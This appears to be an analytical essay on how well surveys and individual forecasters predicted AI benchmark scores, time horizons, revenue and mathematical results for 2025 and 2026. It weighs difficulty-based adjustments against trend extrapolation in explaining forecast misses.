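SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that companies were training hard for it, that reasoning systems suited it and that scores usually climb quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80 percent. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause, since estimates of the error rate ran from 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 makes that cause more plausible, because it found faulty tests in at least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it examined. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to limit an honest solver to about 84 percent. If faulty questions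 were the cause, a forecast below the trend would have been right because of the test's ceiling, even if software repairs had got no harder.

The respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. The two groups were about equally accurate, with a small advantage for the group that expected slower progress that could easily be chance. One year and five benchmarks are too little evidence to tell which group had the better general outlook.

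### Cybench and the feeling that a test is hard

Among the benchmarks, the median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI's reading of those explanations is the closest the AI records come to direct evidence of forecasters using the difficulty argument. Respondents said they expected the benchmark to be quite hard, and they didn't extend its existing trend. Epoch AI couldn't tell how they turned that expectation into a particular number.

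That makes the Cybench forecasts a poor test of lowering a forecast to allow for difficulty, because these respondents seem not to have calculated a trend to go below. Saying that the benchmark is hard mostly repeats the information in the starting score of 35 percent, which already reflected how hard the tasks were for existing systems. The rise in earlier scores would have shown how quickly systems were getting better at them.

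Many respondents also gave a reason unrelated to the tasks. They thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that a system could carry out cyberattacks. It makes sense to consider this when the question asks for the best reported score, but they gave it too much weight.

A comparison with OSWorld gives a rough idea of how much these two reasons added to the error on Cybench. Cybench scores rose from 35 to 82 percent, and OSWorld scores rose from 24.5 to 72.6 percent. Each rise is a gain of about 2.1 units of ability on the item-response scale introduced earlier. The median forecasts implied a gain of 1.5 units on OSWorld but only 1.1 on Cybench. If respondents had expected as much progress on Cybench as on OSWorld, their median would have been about 71 percent instead of 62. By this estimate, a little under half of the 20-point miss came from whatever made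 Cybench seem special, and the rest came from expecting too little progress on both benchmarks. The comparison assumes that one unit means the same on each benchmark, which is only roughly true.

Respondents argued more clearly from difficulty when the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. The median probability was 30 percent, and many said a system would struggle to develop a truly novel threat. As far as Epoch AI's writer knows, they were right. But a system could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving enough help to someone with basic training, and OpenAI did raise the rating. An event with a probability of 30 percent should happen fairly often, so this one result doesn't prove the forecast wrong. It does show how people can judge a task's difficulty correctly and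 still be misled about an outcome that doesn't depend on that task.

### A forecaster who aimed high

Cotra finished third of the 421, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, before the o3 announcement, so she was working from older, lower scores and still expected too much.

On the wider effects of AI, she somewhat overestimated public concern and greatly underestimated revenue. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, the opposite of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

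Cotra's record is a counterexample to the claim that everyone is too cautious about AI. Cutting her expected gains for 2025 by 10 or 20 percent would probably have improved most of her benchmark forecasts, because her expectations were too high. That improvement would not show whether the benchmarks had become harder at a faster rate, and the same cut would have made her FrontierMath forecast worse.

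Survey respondents as a whole also overestimated public concern. The median respondent thought 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6 percent. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number like 1 or 2 percent. When the starting value is below half a percent, a round number can easily be off by more than a factor of two.

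### Panels on 2026

The questions in AI Digest's 2026 survey don't close until the end of December, but some forecasts from a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute can already be judged. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and the writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with results up to October 2026.

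| Question | Typical or group forecast | Todd's median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
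| Annualized AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (leading companies) | $100 billion by July (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Todd scored most of these forecasts before their deadlines. Early scoring mainly reveals forecasts that were too low, so his count of two misses, both far too low, is biased towards his conclusion. His own revenue forecast may still turn out too high. But early scoring can't explain the size of the gaps in the first two rows. On LiveCodeBench Pro, systems had reached more than double his forecast a full year before the deadline.

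He explained the misses by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the older, slower rate would return, so he often forecast something halfway between. The same approach applied to the time horizon at the end of 2026 would give about 26 hours, which is halfway, measured in doublings, between the 16 hours implied by the long trend and the 43 implied by the trend since 2024. That is 0.7 doublings below the faster trend, more than twice the allowance in the invented series. A reader who saw only the 26 and the 43 might mistake the gap for caution about harder tasks, but it comes entirely from doubt about which trend to use.

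That doubt was reasonable at the time. With so few data points after the change of pace, a forecaster who gave the two rates even odds would have been right to forecast something between them. The forecast missed because the faster rate continued, but one such outcome can't show that even odds were a mistake.

Todd also admits he hadn't appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Someone who expects equal gains in points makes much the same error as Wagenaar and Sagaria's students, and will forecast too low even with good data. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

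The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact when surveyed in April and May 2026 than they had the previous summer. The institute also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People can raise a forecast to correct an earlier error or because they are overreacting to recent news, so the revisions alone don't show which forecasts were better.

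### The surprise in mathematics

Mathematics may have produced the largest miss. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the prize problems, and by October it was claiming hundreds of other results. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the prize solution, and doing so could take years. If it holds, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

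Forecasters had no trend to extend, because AI had never solved a famous problem. A forecaster in that position needs another quantity that rises steadily and some idea of the level at which the first success will come. FrontierMath scores were an obvious candidate for that quantity.

Todd had that candidate and still gave only a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. He didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. The second reason was a respectable argument from difficulty. It was based on a particular barrier that no earlier system had needed to cross, rather than on mathematics getting steadily harder, which past progress would already reflect. Under the growth model, such a barrier can justify a forecast below the trend, but the argument appears to have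 been wrong in this case.

Cotra made a similar judgement in January 2026. She thought that by the end of the year AI systems probably wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She expected about one in five of her judgements of this kind to be wrong.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In the forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought this might raise METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings below eight hours. He hadn't given eight hours as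 his median, so this isn't a miss in the same sense as the others.

Greenblatt's argument is the opposite of the one from difficulty. He saw reinforcement learning as a strong reason for the trend to speed up, then found that it had sped up only a little. He estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. A forecaster who raised her median by two doublings because of reinforcement learning would have done worse than one who extended the latest rate.

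The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, and progress accelerates sharply. The project later compared the scenario with events and found that actual progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. It then raised that figure to about 75 percent. Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent.

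Readers had begun checking the scenario's forecasts within months. In a LessWrong thread from August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the scenario had forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best system scored 75 percent. The best score was still below 85 percent at the end of the year. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-5 could do tasks of only 25 minutes at 80 percent success, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any system would get close in time.

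No system reached the four-hour mark within the roughly nine months the scenario had allowed from its publication. The real systems took about twelve months, which is close to 75 percent of the predicted pace. Naam dates the four-hour mark to Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and Todd has the horizon passing three hours in April. Extending METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, would have been much too slow. Starting from the 20 minutes that o3 managed in April 2025, that trend gives about 65 minutes a year later, nearly two doublings too low.

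*AI 2027* forecast an explosion in AI research but still underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, which is 0.8 doublings higher.

The scenario follows the path its creators thought most likely, which can be much faster than their median forecast, so it shouldn't be judged as a median forecast, as Todd himself points out. Its pace is still worth comparing with results because the argument for acceleration depends on it, but the comparison is little help in working out their median.

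Todd judged that company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic. He found that the safer assumption was that anything a chief executive promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Such promises can be hard to score. For example, whether OpenAI met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 depends on how often an intern has to succeed. OpenAI announced that month that it had met the goal, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It later reported that agents had a 35 percent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours.

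### Success on real research work

Naam believes that forecasters who rely on benchmarks are overestimating AI by more each month. He made an earlier version of this argument in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). His November article adds newer figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and is the most serious argument that a lower median would have served forecasters well in 2026.

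He begins with a rule of thumb that every five points on Epoch AI's capability index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every four months. Todd used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compares this with his estimates of 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the gap described earlier. The gap is more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027* scenario.

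Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a gap of that size in about seven doublings, so his argument depends mainly on the slower growth he finds at OpenAI between June and October.

There are good reasons to expect AI's progress on real work to lag behind its progress on benchmark tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself has acknowledged between its original tasks and ordinary jobs. A computer can score every task automatically, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with others, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. If AI systems are improving quickly at clean tasks but slowly at handling these complications, their time horizon will grow more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. Narayanan, a computer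 scientist, argues that people will keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He expects this work to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can write down.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who argued that METR's horizon, the capability index and RE-Bench all show exponential growth, so very powerful AI is near. Naam's data weaken that inference, but they don't show that progress on the benchmarks themselves departed from those trends.

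### What can be said against Naam

Much of the apparent slowness may come from his choice of an 80 percent success threshold. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October, given earlier for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, allow a rough check. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth in seven months |
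|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.4 doublings |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 doublings |

The horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark trend, while the horizon at 80 percent barely moved. This is because agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattens the curve of success against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 80 percent only at much shorter tasks. The 80 percent figures also lie far below the range of the data, which starts at two hours. Naam's estimate is better founded than this one because he had OpenAI's fuller results. But this check suggests that "real work is improving slowly" may be true of work that has to succeed four times in five and much less true of work that someone can retry.

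A forecaster who expected the benchmark rate to hold over those seven months would have predicted about 1.6 doublings. That forecast would have been 0.2 doublings too high at 50 percent success and 1.2 too high at 80 percent. Lowering it by 0.3 doublings would have made it slightly more accurate at 50 percent but still left it 0.9 too high at 80 percent.

The tasks may also have changed. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may give agents a different mix of work as the agents improve. The success rate will understate the improvement if researchers give agents harder problems, and overstate it if they learn which jobs to keep away from agents. METR avoids this problem by giving every system the same tasks, but those tasks are artificial, which Witkin criticises.

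OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents more valuable than a horizon of 16 minutes suggests. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep access to the best coding agents. By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. However, the researchers were describing their own company's product, and they don't pay to use it. They may also value a tool that often fails, as long as its failures set them back only a little.

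The systems' general ability also kept rising. On OpenAI's version of the capability index, the company's progress since August 2025 ran at 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024. This is consistent with Naam's conclusion, because he argues that the index no longer tracks real work. But he relies on a period of only four months, and OpenAI updated its methods between its September and November reports. A slow spell of that length would not be unusual in most of the data series that forecasters extend.

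### Which cause made the medians low

A forecaster can divide her miss exactly into three parts if she recorded her median, the trend value she used, and the trend value that the best data available at the time would have given. The gap between the trend value she used and her median is her allowance for tasks getting harder. The gap between the two trend values is the error from using slow or outdated data. The gap between the trend value from the best data and the outcome is the trend's own error.

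On the revenue question in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 0.93 doublings too low. Of that, 0.45 doublings came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an old figure for OpenAI. The true value was about $6.4 billion. The other 0.48 came from expecting revenue to multiply by 3.4 in a year when it multiplied by almost five. Many respondents said they were extending past growth of two or three times a year, and Epoch AI reports none who said that revenue would get harder to find. On that evidence, the outdated starting value and a change in the trend explain the miss, and there is no need to assume that respondents also lowered their forecasts because they expected growth to get harder.

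The other records are incomplete in different ways. Steinhardt's forecasters and the researchers asked about unsolved mathematics had no trend to extend. The Cybench respondents had one but apparently ignored it, so nobody can say how far below the trend they went. Todd explains that he blended a fast trend with a slow one but doesn't give the two values for each question. The records of the 2022 tournament include forecasts and written reasons but no calculated trend.

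Only one of these forecasts, Cotra's FrontierMath forecast for 2026, gives both the unadjusted and adjusted figures and a reason for the adjustment that resembles difficulty. The unadjusted figure was closer to the result, and the adjustment allowed for a score nearing its maximum. Five years of AI forecasts therefore include a great many low medians but almost no direct tests of lowering a forecast because tasks get harder.

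A median can also fall below the trend by mistake, and readers may take the gap for a deliberate allowance. Cotra forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the end of 2026. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. Her median is almost half a doubling below that, probably because of an arithmetic slip. Someone who recalculated her trend later might instead conclude that she expected growth to get harder.

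### Why real work may give a different answer

Companies focus their training on certain tasks because a computer can mark them, and these tasks also make good benchmarks. When a benchmark becomes well known, more effort goes into the skills it measures, which can offset rising difficulty as long as the effort keeps growing. Nobody can direct effort at a whole research job in the same way. A forecaster might therefore be right to extend the trend for a benchmark but forecast below it for the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

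This wouldn't be a general rule about real-world outcomes, however. Forecasters underestimated revenue and, slightly, the share of work done with AI help, but they overestimated public concern. Todd says that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or national income by now. These quantities depend on prices, habits, regulation and news as well as on what AI systems can do, and each has its own past trend to extrapolate.

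For work inside AI companies, that history is less than a year long. OpenAI's figures begin in January 2026, and Google has published figures for only one period. If a forecaster lowers a benchmark trend to predict real work, she should record the adjustment as a conversion between two measures, just as she would when converting an ability index into a score. She can use OpenAI's next few reports to help estimate the size of that conversion, without having to judge whether the remaining tasks look hard.
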